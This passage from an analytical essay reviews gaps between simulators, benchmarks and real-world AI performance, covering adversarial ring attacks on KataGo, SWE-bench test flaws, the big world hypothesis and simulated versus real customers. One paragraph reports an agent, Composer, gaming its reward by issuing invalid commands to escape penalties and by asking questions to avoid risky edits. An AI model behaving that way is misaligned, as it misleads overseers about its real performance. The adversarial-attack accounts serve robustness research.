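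This is a distribution gap with perfect rules. Every ring position is legal, and KataGo's simulator would have handled it correctly, but the positions hardly ever came up in practice games. (One could count the opponent as part of the environment and call its unexpected replies a dynamics gap. But the rules would still be right, and KataGo would still need practice against different opponents.)

### Three defences that failed

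If KataGo lost because it had too little practice with ring positions, more practice should help. Its developer began adding hand-written ring positions to its training in December 2022. Games starting from them made up 0.08% of practice games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then almost never won, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 visits.

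In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) produced a ring attacker that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It won 27% against the network with 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. An attacker using this "gift" won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

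In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which beat the May 2024 version.

They also tested a systematic version of this defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They tested Wu's explanation by building a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

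| Defence | Games won by the strongest ring attacker, with 65,536 visits per move for the defender |
|---|---|
| Hand-written positions added to training (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The vision transformer also lost, which suggests that the original network's design was not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Too little practice is still a plausible cause, because the transformer, like the original network, learned only from games against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a network explores less when its only opponent has the same strengths and weaknesses as it does.

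Nine rounds of training helped. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and it won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move but only 4% when it used 4,096. But the defence did not generalise well. KataGo learned to handle rings like those it had met and still lost to rings with a slightly different shape inside, a difference that hardly matters to a human player.

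Tseng and colleagues found that training a Go program to defend against any fixed attack took little computing power, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program secure. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

Ordinary play would probably not have revealed the problem. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Lee is therefore right that skill from self-play transfers to games against people, as long as they are not looking for a flaw. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates they report are a poor guide to how often other systems would fail.

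### Code that passes its tests

Programming languages don't define good software the way Go's rules define winning, so developers use tests, which run a program and check some of its results. SWE-bench is built from problems that people reported to open-source projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, writes a change called a patch, and succeeds if the patch passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems that people checked for quality.

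In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, compared such tests with its own review of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of tasks, with a margin of error of 19 points either way because there were only 18 tasks. The reviewers counted a patch as ready to use only if they found no serious fault in its function, tests, documentation, formatting or general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring had overestimated the model's ability.

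METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know who had written which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided all approval rates by 68% to allow for differences of opinion. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

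Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. METR doesn't claim that this is the best the models can do. They had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent models may do better.

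Tests can also reject good patches. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the solution and so rejected working patches. OpenAI also describes a test that covered too much. The original patch fixed three problems in a mathematics program, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

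METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 problems they checked. The rates probably differ because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to have bad tests. OpenAI's 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

Replacing the tests did not solve the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reported that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of the same general kind, were broken. It explains that programmers write tests to check one specific change, usually after a long discussion with colleagues, so the tests often reject other valid solutions. These audits make Clark's comparison of GDPval with SWE-bench less encouraging.

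In all of these cases, the computer ran the code correctly and the score was wrong. This is an objective gap, and it can arise without a simulator. When Jackson and colleagues trained Composer on real users, they at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts drew no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

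### More code than software

Writing good code is only one part of producing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

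The effect on finished software was much smaller. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They attribute the pattern to bottlenecks in the work people still have to do between writing code and releasing it.

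They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with this elasticity is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work that AI does and H is the work that people do. If both start at 1 and A rises by 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an illustration and not an estimate from the study, but they show how a huge increase in code can produce a small increase in releases.

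This result fits Lee's view that other people slow AI's effect on work. It is weaker evidence about whether skills transfer from a simulator, because an agent could write perfect code and still have to wait for someone to decide what the product should do.

### What a body would have changed

These programs write proofs that Lean accepts and beat professionals at Go, though none of them has a body. If intelligence had to be grounded in the physical world, as Brooks proposed, we would expect them to struggle even with orderly tasks like these.

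KataGo's defeats probably don't support Brooks, because it is hard to see how a body would have prevented them. Unlike a real forest, a real Go board has no information that the simulated one lacks. If a robot arm had played all of KataGo's practice games with real stones, large rings would have been just as rare, and the network would have learned the same bad habit, only much more slowly.

Unpredictability explains the defeats better. Go is a closed world, but it has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to cover in training. An opponent can choose legal positions that training hardly covered, so a system can meet surprises even when its programmer has listed every rule. How much of the game the training covered therefore matters more here than whether the world is open or closed.

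In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu argue that physical work will limit AI's effect on jobs. They divide the economy into work that only processes information and work that needs a body or physical presence. Each kind depends on the other, so they expect additional intelligence to help less and less. For instance, a perfect lesson plan does not replace a teacher in the room. This is plausible for teaching, but software development requires hardly any physical work, and the number of releases still rose far less than the amount of code.

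SWE-bench's tests accept some bad patches and reject some good ones. These errors have little to do with embodiment or unpredictability, and would still occur if a robot typed the patches on a real keyboard.

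## Events that no simulator lists

A wet towel over the thermometer could never come up during practice in the bedroom program, because the program contains no towels. The rings that beat KataGo, by contrast, could have come up in its practice games. Many people who doubt that simulators can prepare a machine for the world are thinking of events like the towel, and their argument starts from a distinction older than most AI research.

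### Eggs, chess and picnics

The statistician Leonard Savage drew the distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth one point, a ruined omelette is worth nothing, and having to wash a saucer subtracts 0.2 points. If one egg in ten is rotten, breaking the sixth egg into the bowl earns 5.4 points on average, using the saucer earns 5.7, and throwing the egg away earns 5. Breaking it straight into the bowl is the best choice only if fewer than one egg in 25 is rotten.

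Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were calculating this way, with a probability for every state of the world and a value for every outcome. The cook's problem is a small world because it has two states, three actions and a known result for each combination. If the theory were applied to a whole life, a person would have to choose a single plan at the start that covered everything that might ever happen. Savage thought this was absurd, and wrote that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. He meant the theory for problems that a person can separate from the rest of the world, but he admitted that he could not fully explain how people separate them.

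The theory fails for chess and picnics for different reasons. All possible games of chess could in principle be listed, but the list would be far too long to go through. With a picnic, nobody can list everything that might affect it, such as wasps, a closed road or a guest who has just become a vegetarian. Later writers call settings like the picnic large worlds.

Adding an entry for "something else", with a probability of 1%, doesn't help much, because choosing an action also requires knowing what each action would lead to. "Something else" could be a wet towel covering the thermometer, or the thermometer falling onto the heater. Under the towel, the thermometer reads too low, so the controller should turn the heater off sooner than the reading suggests. On the heater, it reads too high, so the controller should leave the heater on for longer.

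### Deciding what is relevant

Somebody has to decide what matters when defining a small problem within a large world. The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is a narrow version of this difficulty, and it is why the omelette program had to be given information about the rain.

Dennett described a broader version in 1984 with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell the third to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, finding thousands of them and marking each one to be ignored, until the bomb explodes.

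In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) generalize the third robot's problem. To search for the relevant features of a situation, an algorithm needs a defined set of candidates. Choosing that set is another problem of relevance, which needs its own set of candidates, and so on without end. They also argue that nobody can write a general test for relevance, because relevant features have nothing in common across situations. The thickness of water matters to a single-celled paramecium, which has to drill through it as if it were syrup, but hardly matters to a porpoise. They conclude that no algorithm can completely capture how living things decide what is relevant, and they trace the ability to decide this to organisms having goals of their own.

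The regress shows that no system can justify every choice of what to consider by first searching through the alternatives, but living things don't do this either. Evolution and training both stop the regress by selecting responses that have worked. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate part of the process, and deny only that they can capture all of it. Even if they are right, a machine could still pick out the relevant features more often than any person does, and reliability depends on how often it does so.

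In his earlier paper, Jaeger wrote that an algorithm has access to the whole of its small world. This seems to conflict with the example of the heater's controller, which receives one thermometer reading and has to act without information about whether the window is open. If he answered that the readings are the controller's whole world, the towel would still enter that world as a series of readings that barely rise while the heater is on.

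### People also work with incomplete lists

Someone who wakes up in an overheated bedroom has probably never considered that a towel might be covering the thermometer. They turn off the heater because the room is too hot, then look for the cause. The economist Herbert Simon called this bounded rationality. People rely on rules of thumb that are good enough in the situations they usually meet, and stop looking once they have an acceptable answer.

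An engineer can also give a heater a rule of thumb, such as "switch off after an hour if the reading has not risen". This rule covers the towel, a broken thermometer and causes the engineer never thought of. ANYmal's training on rigid ground may have prepared it for mud in a similar way, because different causes had similar effects. But the heater's rule would also turn it off on a freezing night when somebody had left the window open and needed the heat, and it would not address a thermometer that had fallen onto the heater.

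Jaeger and colleagues object that a rule of thumb takes relevance for granted, because somebody has already decided which features it should respond to. This is true of the heater, whose engineer decided that a reading is a bad sign if it fails to rise. But people get many of their rules from evolution, parents and teachers, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot cope with surprises. They have a great many rules and can often make up a new one on the spot. A machine that could do this would still have an incomplete list, as people do.

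### Agents smaller than their world

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the big world hypothesis. Javed had already presented the idea in a seminar at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (Amii, 2023). The hypothesis, as quoted in Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent cannot observe the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it should keep learning. For example, a delivery robot with limited memory may do better to learn this week's roadworks and forget last month's than to settle on one fixed policy.

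Jeen reports two reasons Javed and Sutton give for doubting that bigger computers would solve the problem. More computing power allows finer sensors, which produce more data to predict. It also makes other agents harder to simulate. Nearly random moves imitate a beginner at Go fairly well, but imitating AlphaZero requires a model of its whole complicated policy.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gives a reason that doesn't depend on trends in computing. An agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent. That part alone would be as big as the agent, leaving no room to model anything else. This argument rules out only exact models. A model that leaves out almost everything can still be useful, as a road map is to a driver.

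Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) expressed this idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They place the agent inside its environment, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a developer can in principle make the agent larger than its environment. One of their example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells can be an agent that receives inputs and produces outputs at its edge. Because the grid is infinite, it is always larger than the agent.

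They then define a quantity called interactivity, which measures how complicated an agent's future behaviour is and how much its past helps to predict it:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the past. An agent that outputs only zeros has almost no interactivity because its future is simple, and neither does one that outputs coin flips, because its past doesn't help describe its future. An agent that keeps repeating the same 1,000 random digits has high interactivity, because describing the next 1,000 takes about 1,000 digits from scratch but very few given the past. An agent with room to store only 100 digits could not repeat that sequence, which illustrates why an agent's size limits its interactivity.

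No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replaced it with prediction error for training. The agent tries to predict its own future inputs and outputs, and its score is how much better it predicts if it keeps learning than if it is frozen. An agent that stops learning is the same as its frozen copy and scores zero, so the researchers can prove that it does worse than it could. The proof applies to agents that are rewarded for continuing to learn, and it doesn't show that a walking robot must keep learning. The researchers call their claim that interactivity measures the ability to adapt speculative and philosophical.

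They also tested agents that observed only their own actions. A common type of deep nonlinear network soon lost its interactivity, while a deep linear network sustained it, and adding layers increased it further. The test was small and artificial, but it suggests that some ordinary networks may be poorly suited to learning indefinitely.

### Simulators that stay too big

If agents will face a world too big for them, they could practise in a simulator that is also too big for them. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing tests of continual learning do not provide such a simulator. A typical test suddenly rearranges the pixels in a fixed collection of images, whereas most real settings change gradually. In these tests, once a network is large enough, making it larger hardly helps.

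They propose two conditions for a better simulator. First, a larger agent should always do substantially better, with its error falling in proportion to 1/cᵏ, where c is the amount of information about the past that the agent can keep. With k = 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. Second, the best possible agent of any fixed size should never stop learning. It will have to forget some things to make room for others, which does no harm if the forgotten things are useless for predicting the future.

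Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so the rules fit on eight lines, yet Rule 110, like the Game of Life, can carry out any computation. The agent sees part of the row and tries to predict what will appear there next, which also depends on cells outside its view. When Kumar and colleagues trained networks on this task, the error fell as the number of layers increased, roughly as they wanted.

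Rule 110 is too big for the agent, as chess was for Savage, because the agent cannot work through all the consequences of the rules even though every rule is listed. Practice in such a simulator might teach an agent to keep learning and to choose what to forget, but the agent would never encounter an event that the rules cannot produce.

Jeen measured how much a heating controller could gain by learning while running. His controller began with no simulator and no records of the building. It spent three hours testing the settings whose effects its model predicted with the least certainty, then ran the heating and cooling for a year, updating its model of the building once a day. He compared it with a conventional controller that followed fixed rules, and with a learned policy trained in a simulator of the same building for the equivalent of ten years.

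| Building | Emissions with fixed rules (tonnes of CO₂) | Learning on the job | Ten years of practice in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use, Athens | 68.1 | 46.7 | 45.5 |
| Office, Athens | 9.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.8 |

All three kept the buildings at a comfortable temperature on at least 97% of days. In two of the buildings, a controller that learned while running the building did almost as well as one with ten years of practice, although in Denmark there was little room to improve on fixed rules. In the office, practice cut emissions by a further 23%. The results show that a controller can adapt to an unfamiliar building. They don't show whether it can handle events the software leaves out, because the test buildings were also simulations.

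### Whether growing models converge on one account of reality

A rival to the big world hypothesis offers more hope to anyone who wants to build a simulator of everything. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, and models that learn enough from either should come to represent that world in similar ways.

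A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures usually get similar lists. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in both and counted how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its grouping of the captions matched a vision model's grouping of the pictures. One explanation they offer is that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them.

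Jeen argues that if learned simulators converged on whatever process generates reality, a policy trained in one should transfer to the real world without further training. He expects the world to remain too big for AI systems in the short run and to get smaller in the long run.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks can represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance similarity. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, measured how much similarity remained, and used that as the zero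 point. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Items still had similar close neighbours in networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text, but the distances between items did not match.

Some of the similarity may also come from the way people design networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a scale where 1 means identical structure. It scored untrained models, whose numbers were still random, at 0.864 and trained ones at 0.612. It concludes that language models come to represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

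Even if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, it is mostly about which things are alike, whereas a simulator has to predict what happens after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls extending the hypothesis to such predictions "largely unexplored". Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong about rare events. Ring attacks beat several leading Go programs, so systems trained in similar ways can have the same weakness.

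The hypothesis does suggest that a model could make up for an incomplete simulator with what it has learned elsewhere. For example, a model trained on text from the web was probably trained on descriptions of both towels and thermometers, and could work out that a towel would interfere with a thermometer even if no simulator had ever put them together.

### Changing the rules on purpose

In 2019 DARPA announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that tried to test responses to the unexpected directly. Its manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of a chess game whose rules change partway through. He asked whether an AI system could work out what had changed and adapt if the board grew or rooks started to move like bishops.

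The research teams used familiar tasks such as balancing a pole, playing Monopoly, knocking down structures in a clone of Angry Birds, and gathering materials in a version of Minecraft. Some teams built AI systems, while others designed secret changes to the tasks. These changes affected anything from the properties of single objects to the rules and the behaviour of other players. In the pole-balancing task, for instance, the evaluators could alter gravity or the pole's length.

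Each trial started with ordinary rounds, and from some point on every round contained the change. A system got credit for detecting the change only if it raised no alarm before it and raised one afterwards. If the change came in round 31, a system that first raised the alarm in round 33 had detected it with a delay of two rounds, while one that raised a false alarm in round 12 failed the trial. Without the rule against earlier alarms, a system could have earned full marks by raising the alarm in every round.

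The evaluators scored recovery separately, by comparing a system's performance after the change with a baseline system's performance before it. In some trials they told the system when the change had happened, which helped distinguish a system that didn't notice a change from one that noticed but couldn't cope.

HYDRA, a system that Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues built for the programme, shows how recovery can work. It planned its actions with a model of the task and compared the model's predictions with what happened. If the two differed too much, it searched for changes to the model, such as a different value for gravity, that would make the predictions fit. It could recover from some changes after fairly few rounds, because adjusting one number needs much less data than retraining a network. However, HYDRA could adjust only the parts of the model that its designers had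 specified, so it could discover a change in gravity only because they had included gravity among those parts.

Detection does not depend on such a list in the same way. A system can detect that its predictions have failed without identifying the cause, and then slow down, stop or ask for help. Stopping is a good response for a parcel-sorting machine but a poor one for a car in the middle of a junction, where driverless cars stopped during a power cut.

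### Learning a game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a coloured grid. A player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and how to win. A model is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it gets little credit for winning by trying everything. People have solved all the games.

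The best AI score at release was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard figure is the fairer comparison with earlier models. The gap between the two scores also shows how much the result depended on the software around the model, particularly on how it handled the record of earlier moves.

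Scores on these games were close to zero in March and rose more than a hundredfold in six months. This rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what algorithms can do in unfamiliar situations. Jaeger and colleagues wrote that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that are not already coded into their small world, but a model playing these games has to work out for itself what the problem is, including which of the coloured shapes matter. If algorithms could not do this, scores should have stayed close to zero.

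A defender of the limit can reply that the foundation, not the model, decided that there would be a grid, a few possible actions and a way to win. Developers also knew the format after March and could train on similar games, which made the test more familiar. Both points are fair, but we would also expect such training to help if coping with novelty is a skill that improves with practice. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

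The games are nevertheless closed worlds. Later levels can add new elements, but these were in the program from the start, and a player who experiments for long enough will find rules that keep working. Nothing outside the program interrupts the game or changes its goal, whereas in real work someone may unplug the screen or a customer's complaint may change the task. Players can also experiment with little risk, because a wasted move loses a few points and breaks nothing.

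SAIL-ON went further by changing the rules during play, but its evaluators still had to think of each change and program it. The system being tested can't distinguish planned surprises from unplanned ones, so practice with planned ones may well help with real ones. But such tests can't give a failure rate for the real world, because nobody knows how often a bedroom, a road or a warehouse will produce a kind of change that the evaluators didn't think of. If a system recovers from 90 of 100 planned changes, that result covers only the kinds of change they did think of, in the proportions they chose.

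## Simulated people and real people

A customer who wants a refund may not have the order number, or may give the wrong one. She may not mention that she has already worn the shoes, perhaps because she doesn't know it matters or because she knows it could hurt her claim. If the shop's AI agent asks too many questions, she may give up, and if it offers her 10% off, she may hold out for 20%. Once customers discover that the agent gives a discount to anyone who complains, more of them will complain.

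Most tests of customer-service agents replace the customer with a simulated user, a language model with written instructions about who it is and what it wants. The simulated user is the test's transition model, so if its replies differ from real customers' replies, the test has a dynamics gap, even if it uses the shop's real database and refund rules.

Suppose each question an agent asks gives a real customer a 5% chance of giving up. An agent that asks ten questions will lose about 40% of its customers. If the simulated user never gives up, the ten questions do no harm in the simulator, and training there gives the agent no incentive to ask fewer.

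Language models are at a disadvantage when simulating people because developers train them to be helpful assistants. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) think this training is why simulated users write long, polite messages that explain all their reasoning. In their maths tutoring sessions, real users averaged about 16 words per message, while a simulated user with basic instructions averaged nearly 90.

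### 451 people in place of a simulated customer

τ-bench is a widely used test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up customers and change their bookings or orders, but it has to follow company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave that part to people instead.

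The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 451 adults in the United States. Each read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played the customer in a chat with the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The team then ran the same tasks with the same agent, but with 31 language models playing the customer.

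The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8%. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but 22.2% with the most favourable simulated customer, a reduction of nearly two fifths.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent's search failed, so it had to ask again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a different trip.

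These differences were typical of GPT-4o. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. Polite expressions appeared in 49% of its messages and 15% of people's. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for the agent.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare the 31 models, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. They counted features of the customers' messages, such as how often they were short or polite, and scored each feature by

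similarity = 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the model's figure and H is the figure for people. Equal figures score 100, and a model that does something twice as often as people scores 67. GPT-4o's 1% of short messages scores only 7.

The researchers averaged these similarities into four scores, for the style of the messages, the way customers give details, their questions and doubts, and their reactions when something goes wrong. For the fifth score, which compares outcomes, they sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulated customer and with people at each level, and subtracted the average difference from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. The index is the average of all six scores.

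The researchers also compared the groups of people with one another, to find out how high a realistic customer could be expected to score.

| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Giving details | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Questions and doubts | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
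| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any model. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5. Four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to realism.

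Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very unlike a person, but the agent's success rates with it differed from the human rates only about as much as the rates for different groups of people differed from each other. Its errors may have cancelled out, with clear messages making the tasks easier and something else making them harder. If so, the match might disappear with a different agent.

The index also mostly compares averages. A model that simulated the same average customer 165 times could score well on it, but a real agent has to handle some people who write three words and others who write three paragraphs.

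### When the customer and the score disagree

τ-bench decides automatically whether the agent succeeded, mainly by checking whether the database ends up exactly as the test's designers expected. Zhou and colleagues also asked the people who had played the customers. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. Of the conversations that passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance were also almost the same whether or not the conversation had passed.

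The automatic check can reject a good solution, as SWE-bench's tests can, but a customer can also leave happy after the agent has refunded the wrong item. An agent that refuses a refund because company policy forbids it has done its job, but people reported this kind of refusal as a "no" on the survey. The automatic check passed 81% of these conversations. Other researchers have also found mistakes in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. Much of this is an objective gap, which a more realistic simulated customer would not close.

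A language model's ratings did not replace the survey either. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. Its overall rating was higher than people's by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Asking the model to be more difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulated customer behave more like a person by giving it new instructions, using GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

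Some habits improved, with polite messages falling from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. People hardly ever used dashes, yet the share of simulated messages containing them rose from 59% to 73%. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues note that this was one small experiment and does not rule out that a better prompt could work.

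The study has other limits. The participants were acting, and somebody about to miss a real flight may be angrier than an actor, or more careful to give the right booking number. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language. They dealt with only one agent, and three conversations per task are too few to show much about any single task. The software that measured reactions to problems searched for certain words anywhere in the conversation, so it could count anger unrelated to any mistake by the agent.

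The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which it judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey responsibly. Some screening was necessary because paid volunteers can be careless. But real customers can be careless too, so the people in the study may have been easier to deal with than the public.

### Which people a simulated user resembles

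In January 2026, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, tested τ-bench's shop tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was always GPT-4o. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

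For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer. They chose 18 tasks, including three that had never succeeded, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to five times. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With Americans it was 45.2%, but the rates at each level of difficulty differed by 15 points on average. The success rate with people was 31% on tasks that had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and only 39% on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five runs.

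Chance probably explains part of this discrepancy. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks that looked impossible would have gone better on a sixth run with the same simulated customer. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the differences between groups of people, since all the groups worked from the same set of tasks.

White Americans who spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, and Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was 8 points among people under 35 and 19 points among people 55 and over, although the older group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer also matched real results less closely for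 African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20 points compared with 12 for Standard American English. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people. The person was at fault in 62% of the failed conversations with people, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it detect when a customer is confused.

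A narrower prompt than the one at Carnegie Mellon, telling the simulated customer to be less polite, reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst. Changing one habit may be easier than changing six at once.

### Medical advice

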